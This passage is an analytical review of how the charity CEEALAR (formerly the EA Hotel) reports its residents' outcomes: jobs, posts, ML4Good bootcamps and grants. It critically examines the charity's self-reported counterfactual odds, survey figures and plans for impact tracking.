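These figures imply about 240 places a year, at around €1,500 each. Participants prepare for 10 to 20 hours and then attend for just over a week, with a lot of coding on the technical courses. Oliveira said selectors cared even more about applicants' plans and motivation than about their technical background. They had added a 15-minute interview because language models had made written applications harder to judge. The organisation had begun with university students but now also wanted experienced professionals. Its board thought advanced AI might arrive soon, and such people could start useful jobs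 without first going through several fellowships.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, has paid for much of this growth. It supported ML4Good in May 2024 and gave another £114,504 in January 2025, according to its *ML4Good* (2025). It then recommended a grant of £709,496 over two years, according to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Twelve bootcamps a year at the average price would cost a little over £300,000, so the larger grant could cover most or all of a programme of that size.

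ML4Good has also spread beyond Britain and France. By spring 2025 it had run bootcamps in Switzerland, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Colombia, and that July it planned its first course on AI governance. A participant in its Singapore bootcamp that September wrote in *Experience Report ML4Good Bootcamp Singapore Sep 25* that they believed it was the organisation's first in Asia. For the late summer and autumn of 2026, ML4Good advertised one bootcamp in Britain and three in France, split evenly between a technical track and a governance and strategy track. It reported that former participants had gone on to organisations including the UK AI Safety Institute, the European Commission and the Future of Life Institute, but did not say how many.

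It is unclear how much of this would have happened without CEEALAR. ML4Good already existed in France, and by October 2023 it was also running bootcamps in Germany and Switzerland. Its French founders would probably have carried on anyway. But according to Oliveira, the team organised one bootcamp at a time until shortly before she joined, when ML4Good became a full-time operation. A former CEEALAR resident helped make that change, and might have stayed in their previous line of work if they hadn't gone to CEEALAR. Even a small share of the credit for a programme that trains 240 people a year could outweigh everything else on CEEALAR's lists, but it could also be worth little if most of the trainees would have entered AI safety anyway.

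### Jobs, fellowships and grants

By October 2020, CEEALAR's residents had earned five jobs and three internships at effective altruist organisations, as well as two doctoral places. Most of the jobs and internships that CEEALAR described involved animals, health or charity research. The clearest result for AI safety was an anonymous resident's three-month work trial at what the hotel called a prominent existential risk organisation. One of the doctoral places went to Rhys Southan, a writer on animal ethics, who was to study personal identity and the ethics of animals and AIs at Oxford. CEEALAR estimated that he would have had a 40% chance of getting the place without the hotel.

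Most of the AI safety residents changed how they spent their days. The table summarises four of the 2019 case studies.

| Resident | Before | At the hotel | Result by November 2019 | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | Oxford graduate with no friends in AI safety | Worked for RAISE and taught himself mathematics and computer science | MIRI summer fellowship, then a job at the Home Office | Corporate job in London (60%) or something more exciting (40%) |
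| Chris Leong | Had studied philosophy and psychology | Read about AI safety and wrote posts | Part-time remote job at Triplebyte, which left time for research | Ordinary software job, probably in Australia |
| Markus Salmela | About two weeks a year of work on effective altruist projects | Finished research on forecasting existential risks | Design work on Intelligence Rising | The same two weeks a year, unless someone else paid his living costs |
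| Davide Zagami | Studied AI safety alone in Italy | Led the writing at RAISE and co-wrote a paper | Still at the hotel, studying alignment and machine learning | Software job in Italy, with his work on AI safety delayed by about a year |

Guests could get help from one another as well as a free room. Leong got his job at Triplebyte, a technology company, after hearing about the company from someone at the hotel. The job was remote and had short hours, so he could keep up his research and attend AI Safety Camp.

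Cunningham's case is less clear. He was 90% confident that he could have joined the MIRI fellowship without the hotel, and by October 2019 he was in the civil service, looking for a way into AI policy. A few years later, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* presented a much-cited method for interpreting a language model's internal workings. Its first author, who wrote it with Ewart and other colleagues, is also called Hoagy Cunningham, but the shared name is not enough to establish that he is the former resident.

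More of the results CEEALAR reported for 2023 were jobs and places in AI safety itself. Bryce, who had run a film-making business, came to the hotel to retrain. He won funding to manage Alignment Ecosystem Development, which builds and maintains online resources for people in the field. In a testimonial for CEEALAR's *Our Alumni*, he called the stay "pivotal" and said it had given him useful contacts and time to research and apply for suitable roles. He did not say whether he would have changed careers without it. Someone able to run a business might have managed the move anyway, though perhaps more slowly and at greater expense.

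Another resident, Eloise, won a place on AI Safety Camp, where she joined a project modelling how language models develop their answers. Sam took part in a summer research programme run by AI Safety Hub. A former data scientist, whom CEEALAR did not name, had used the stay to move towards AI safety research and got into the AI Futures Fellowship in October 2023. By then this person was working in a laboratory at MIT on a language model for studying the small molecules in living things, which has no obvious connection with AI safety.

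Residents also told one another about grants. Morgan, who worked on the resilience of the food supply, described winning "a pretty big grant" after finding that everybody at the hotel was applying for it. Morgan would not otherwise have heard of it. The same could easily happen to someone working on AI safety, who might know just as little about the movement's funders.

In 2023 CEEALAR's operations manager told a prospective donor on Manifund that past guests who had moved into machine learning and AI safety included an engineer at DeepMind, an assistant at Anthropic and a contractor for OpenAI. These are the most impressive employers on CEEALAR's record, but it has not named the three guests. Their jobs could be very different from one another, and "assistant" and "contractor" are vague titles. The manager did not say what the three had done at the hotel or whether their jobs had anything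 to do with safety.

CEEALAR's 2025 appeal quotes an anonymous former resident who wrote that without the hotel, "I might still be editing videos for toxic online business courses". They now host what they describe as the largest French-language podcast on AI safety. Making a podcast draws directly on video-editing experience, so this resident may have had less to learn at the hotel than most, but it could offer them time away from the old job to find a better use for the same skills.

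## How CEEALAR compiled and presented the lists

Most of what outsiders know about the residents' results comes from CEEALAR itself, usually from posts asking for donations. In February 2019, the EA Hotel published data on 19 of its 20 residents. Seven already worked for an effective altruist organisation and were paying for or contributing to their stay, and three more had previously had a job with or a grant from one, so about half of these residents were already known to the movement.

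### The lists of 2019 and 2020

The EA Hotel followed this in March 2019 with a list of what residents had produced, and promised to keep an updated version on its website. It grouped the results by cause and then by person. The number in round brackets after a post was its karma, the net score of readers' votes. Unlike most residents, Chris Leong added, in square brackets, an estimate of how likely he would have been to write each of his posts without the hotel.

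The staff warned readers not to rely on output per pound. They pointed out that an effective altruist in prison would do even better by that measure, because prison is free. They suggested asking whether output per person-day seemed high for an average effective altruist, but did not say what an average effective altruist produces. They also warned that the list left out a lot, since some residents had spent months on unpublished work, and others had mostly read books, talked about research or done therapy on themselves.

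The hotel published a second full list that autumn, and *CEEALAR Fundraiser 9* (CEEALAR, 2020) updated the totals to October 2020. The last three rows of this table can be derived from the others.

| Running total | March 2019 | October 2019 | October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, excluding the building | £66,500 | £110,400 | £170,200 |
| Person-days | 4,000 | 7,600 | 11,800 |
| Forum posts | 29 | 46 | 102 |
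| Karma | About 1,000 | About 1,500 | About 2,500 |
| Cost per person-day | £17 | £15 | £14 |
| Person-days per post | 138 | 165 | 116 |
| Karma per post | 34 | 33 | 25 |

The hotel was cheap at £17 a day, but 138 person-days is about four and a half months of one person's time, which is a lot for a forum post. The comparison is unfair to the hotel in one respect, because the same 4,000 days also went into the RAISE course, the online courses and everything residents did not publish.

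AI safety looks weaker than these totals suggest. The 12 posts in the AI safety section of the March list have 202 karma in total, out of 994 for all the posts with a score. Several have little to do with AI, such as those on paradoxes of infinity, aliens, and whether the winners of a donor lottery should write reports. Only about five concern AI or the theory of rational agents, and together they have 85 karma, less than the 125 for Matt Goldenberg's post on learning a skill from three books. Karma is a poor measure of research, since far more readers can judge advice about learning than an argument about logical counterfactuals, but it is the only measure of quality in the list for the AI safety posts.

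In its October 2019 list, the EA Hotel encouraged guests to share informal progress notes on its website and gave, for most of the new results, the odds that they would have happened without the hotel. The 24 results with odds had an average chance of only 25%, and one anonymous AI safety researcher put four posts at 1% each. These odds were much more flattering to the hotel than Leong's. His odds for six posts add up to 3.95, so by his own estimate he would have written about four of them anyway, and the hotel can take credit for about two. For the two posts about AI, the hotel's share is about a third of one post.

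That November the EA Hotel told donors that, based on these self-reports, it could claim over half of the value of the outputs. This roughly matches the odds given for Leong's six posts and the 24 later results, which average 33% and would leave two thirds for the hotel. But this simple average counts an introductory programming course the same as a published paper, and the hotel did not explain how it had weighed one against the other. Most of the results on the March list had no odds.

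The odds are also only for whether the same piece of work would exist without the hotel. A resident who gives an essay a 1% chance may well be right, because few people would write exactly the same essay in different circumstances, but the resident might instead have written another one or done something more useful. The hotel acknowledged this in its second list and planned to ask residents how their work compared with what they would otherwise have done. CEEALAR used the same kind of odds in the 2020 list but dropped the warning.

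That list also shows that the totals can be misleading. The number of posts more than doubled in a year, even though the pandemic had cut the average number of residents from about 17 to 11. But as many as 35 of the 56 additional posts came from David Kristoffersson and Justin Shovelain, who worked with the strategy research group Convergence. Each of Shovelain's 19 posts had an 80% chance of appearing without CEEALAR, and each of Kristoffersson's had at least a 95% chance. By these figures, CEEALAR was responsible for about four of the 35. Their tallies may also overlap, because both include Convergence publications.

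In the AI safety section of the 2020 list, by contrast, the nine results that were given odds had an average chance of about 15% of happening without CEEALAR, so it could take credit for most of them. Michele Campolo gave nearly all his contributions 25%, including a post on wireheading and his part in a sequence about goal-directed behaviour. Yet the section on existential risks included two posts that Michael Aird had mostly written before he arrived. CEEALAR disclosed this and gave them odds of 90% and 95%. It also listed a recruitment plan by Kristoffersson as new in both 2019 and 2020.

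### Doubts about the evidence in 2019

In the comments on the March list, one reader asked the EA Hotel to add how long each person had stayed. The reader pointed out that some residents who seemed to have produced very little in ten months might have been there for only one. The hotel refused because it thought publishing lengths of stay would push residents towards "legible" work, whose value an outsider can easily check. A resident who knew that donors were counting posts per month might write more posts and spend less time on a hard problem that might yield no results.

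The hotel wanted donors to judge it in aggregate, so that residents whose work was hard to evaluate could "hide behind legible ones". This is a reasonable way to protect speculative research, but it protects idle residents equally well. A donor who sees 29 posts and 4,000 person-days cannot tell whether most residents produced something or a few produced nearly everything. Publishing the range of stays without names would have answered part of the question and put less pressure on individuals.

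The Long-Term Future Fund had rejected the hotel in its April 2019 round. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, wrote that he had since "broadly come around" to the hotel being a good idea because of write-ups by several people. Much less evidence had been available when the fund made its decision. He did not expect the fund to make an exception and consider a grant before its next round, because everyone involved was short of time.

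In longer feedback, Habryka said that he would probably recommend a grant next time, but thought the hotel was more likely than most projects he had supported to do more harm than good. He worried that young, dedicated guests looking for guidance would be easy targets for someone who wanted influence over them. Colbourn replied that the average guest was about 28 and that he was wary of anyone gaining too much influence there. The lists offered no evidence on this question because they recorded achievements, not conflicts or failures.

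A commenter on the October list found it hard to discuss the hotel openly while it was appealing for money. The commenter felt that criticism was antisocial and that praise alone was bad for finding the truth, so it was safest to say nothing. The commenter thought there must be a lot of unspoken scepticism, since the hotel kept running out of money while the movement's main funds collected millions. Someone else suggested that critics might have nothing to add, because anyone who thought the results were poor value for money could point to the hotel's own figures. Others had asked for criticism, and one post had offered $100 for the best argument against donating. The hotel had by then raised about £44,200 from 69 donors, not counting Colbourn.

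In an appeal that year, the EA Hotel also argued for funding it while the evidence was still thin. It wrote that relatively small sums would keep it open long enough to find out whether the experiment was worthwhile. If it closed for lack of money, nobody would find out. That is a good reason to fund a trial, provided that those running it collect the information needed to judge it.

### The case studies

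The EA Hotel had started to do so by November 2019, when it published more than a dozen case studies. Each one described a resident's work, how the hotel had helped, and what the person would probably have done otherwise. Guests met the community and projects manager every fortnight to discuss their work and filled in a survey each month at a group meeting. Those on longer stays had to keep reporting what difference the hotel was making.

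The case studies are better evidence than the odds on the lists, because they compare the stay with how the resident's life would have gone otherwise. Some of the answers are unflattering. Max Carpendale, who studied whether invertebrates can suffer, did not think he had been more productive at the hotel, though he thought it 75% likely that he would not have got his current job without it. Derek Foster, a health economist, would have done similar work elsewhere, perhaps to a lower standard.

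CEEALAR left out these qualifications when it reused some of the stories in *CEEALAR's Theory of Change*, a post from its late 2023 appeal. The post gave three examples of alumni with impactful careers, each with a brief "before" and "after". Foster had been a master's student and became a research analyst. Leong and Hoagy Cunningham had both been likely to take corporate jobs, but Leong now organised an AI safety group and Cunningham was a researcher at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The 2019 case study had recorded Cunningham's view that he could very probably have joined his AI safety fellowship without the hotel. A donor who read only the later version would probably give CEEALAR too much credit.

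In 2019 the hotel had also hoped to track the extra money residents gave to charity and to count changes of career plan, weighted by how much good each was likely to do, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours did. The 2025 appeal included neither figure.

### Rebuilding the record in 2023

Renan Araujo, a prospective donor, asked on Manifund in 2023 for examples of successful projects that would not have happened without CEEALAR. He also asked for an expected success rate and any examples of projects that had done more harm than good. CEEALAR's operations manager, replying for Colbourn, admitted large gaps in what the organisation knew. The pandemic and staff changes had interrupted contact with former residents, and CEEALAR had only recently got back in touch with them.

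He could offer only rough numbers. CEEALAR had some information on about 200 past guests, and at least half still worked on causes that effective altruists prioritise. He estimated that at least a third of that half could not have started or continued such work without CEEALAR. About 10 guests (5% of the 200) were in what he called high-impact roles.

These numbers do not show the success rate Araujo wanted, because he had asked about projects that would not have existed without CEEALAR, and nobody knows how many of the 10 people needed their stay. If the one-third estimate applies to them as well, three or four did. That could still be excellent value, given how little a stay costs, but it would depend almost entirely on what those few people went on to do. The manager apologised for the lack of detail and promised to fix this before CEEALAR next applied for funding.

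On harm, he thought it unlikely that anyone had missed out by coming to Blackpool. He said the community was among CEEALAR's proudest achievements and other projects in the movement had faced far worse problems. Most of the serious failures had affected staff, who had a history of burning out. He did not say whether any resident's project had turned out to be harmful, which was the first part of Araujo's question.

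When CEEALAR appealed for money that autumn, it took all its examples from October 2023 to show how much could happen in a single month: a former resident's place on a fellowship, a grant to launch ML4Good UK and a paper accepted by a workshop. All three were real successes, but October was only when the news came. The work had taken longer, and the former resident had already left the hotel. CEEALAR was confident of similar results in the spring, partly because it had become more selective. The appeal would have been more convincing if CEEALAR had chosen a month in advance and reported whatever happened.

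CEEALAR surveyed its alumni the same year. It reported that 80% of respondents were working in effective altruism, most of them on AI safety, but it did not say how many people had replied. The figure is well above the "at least half" that the operations manager had given for all known guests. Both could be right, because people who have left the movement have less reason to answer a survey from the hotel. For example, if 100 of 200 former guests were still in the movement, and 60 of them replied along with 15 of the 100 who had left, 80% of respondents would be in the movement.

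The alumni page on CEEALAR's website has the same weakness because, as CEEALAR states there, being listed is optional. It covers people who stayed from January 2023 onwards and describes each in a line. About 11 of the 23 people listed have some connection with AI safety, including one who did interpretability research and another who worked on governance. Most of the lines describe what people were doing during their stay, such as "upskilling in machine learning", so readers learn little about what came of it.

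In its 2021/22 annual report to the Charity Commission, CEEALAR referred readers to its outputs page for its achievements. The only programmes it named as having accepted residents were MATS and the PIBBSS fellowship, which studies intelligent behaviour in biological and social systems. Both train people to do research on AI risk. The trustees also set a target for 50% of grantees to go on to develop careers that benefit the public. Further study, internships and charity work could count towards it.

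In the next report, CEEALAR again referred readers to the outputs page and set the same target in almost the same words. In both reports, the trustees wrote that they wanted to "maintain" the percentage but did not say what it was. They were more exact about money, and admitted both times that reserves had fallen below their target of six months' costs.

### The 2025 figures and the plans for tracking

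By November, CEEALAR had hosted 66 grantees in 2025, 36% more than the year before. It told donors that residents were 106% more productive than they would have been elsewhere, and that 89% of them considered CEEALAR more impactful than EA Global, the effective altruism movement's main conference series. The second figure is not very surprising, since a conference lasts a few days and residents can stay for months.

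A gain of 106% means that residents thought they got slightly more than twice as much done. In 2019 the hotel had reported an average gain of 2.2 times. The results are close even though CEEALAR had since changed its director, its focus and nearly all its residents. Living there may double people's output, or people who enjoy living somewhere may tend to report a gain of about that size.

Individual answers vary much more. Linda Linsefors estimated her pace in Sweden at 30% of her pace at the hotel, which makes her more than three times as productive at the hotel. Carpendale reported no gain. In a testimonial on the alumni page, a guest named Alexandra estimated that she had gained at least eight hours a week, about a fifth of an ordinary working week.

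All these people were comparing their stay with a guess about what they would have done otherwise. Someone who would have had a full-time job could honestly report an enormous gain in AI safety work because the hotel had freed their days, but a grant would have done the same. CEEALAR also tells residents in its *End of Stay Report*, the survey they fill in before they leave, that detailed answers provide the evidence it needs to secure further funding. It asks them to be honest and to say what does not work, but residents who are grateful for their stay and know that funders rely on the results are unlikely to guess low.

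In 2025, CEEALAR still argued that promising people are overlooked when they lack a track record that funders can check. It said its staff can judge such people better because they see how residents think, work with others and cope with setbacks. But donors cannot check what the staff have seen. One commenter on *CEEALAR's Theory of Change* had already suggested that a narrower focus on global catastrophic risks would make the charity easier for funders to evaluate.

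In its 2025 appeal, CEEALAR mainly asked readers to vote for it in a donation election. It quoted grateful alumni without naming them or any organisation they had founded. On 1 December, a reader named Yarrow Bouchard asked for any success story in which CEEALAR had been instrumental in starting a charity or another important project. CEEALAR replied on 18 December, citing ML4Good and the impact section of its website, but voting had closed on 7 December.

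CEEALAR planned to make measurement a major focus in 2026. It wanted a dashboard of careers and new projects, figures for the cost of each outcome, and follow-ups with alumni 6, 12 and 24 months after their stay. Its website has an interactive diagram of how it expects to reduce catastrophic risks, and visitors can click on each step to see its assumptions and the indicators for checking them. In 2019, the hotel would not even publish lengths of stay. The new approach brings back the danger it was trying to avoid then, which is that residents may choose projects that will show up on the dashboard.

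Regular follow-ups would at least give a better idea of how many former guests keep working in AI safety, provided that CEEALAR reports how many reply. CEEALAR would need to follow similar people who did not stay at the hotel to find out how many guests would have worked in AI safety anyway. Its committee has scored applicants for years, so CEEALAR could start with those who narrowly missed a place and those who got one but could not come.
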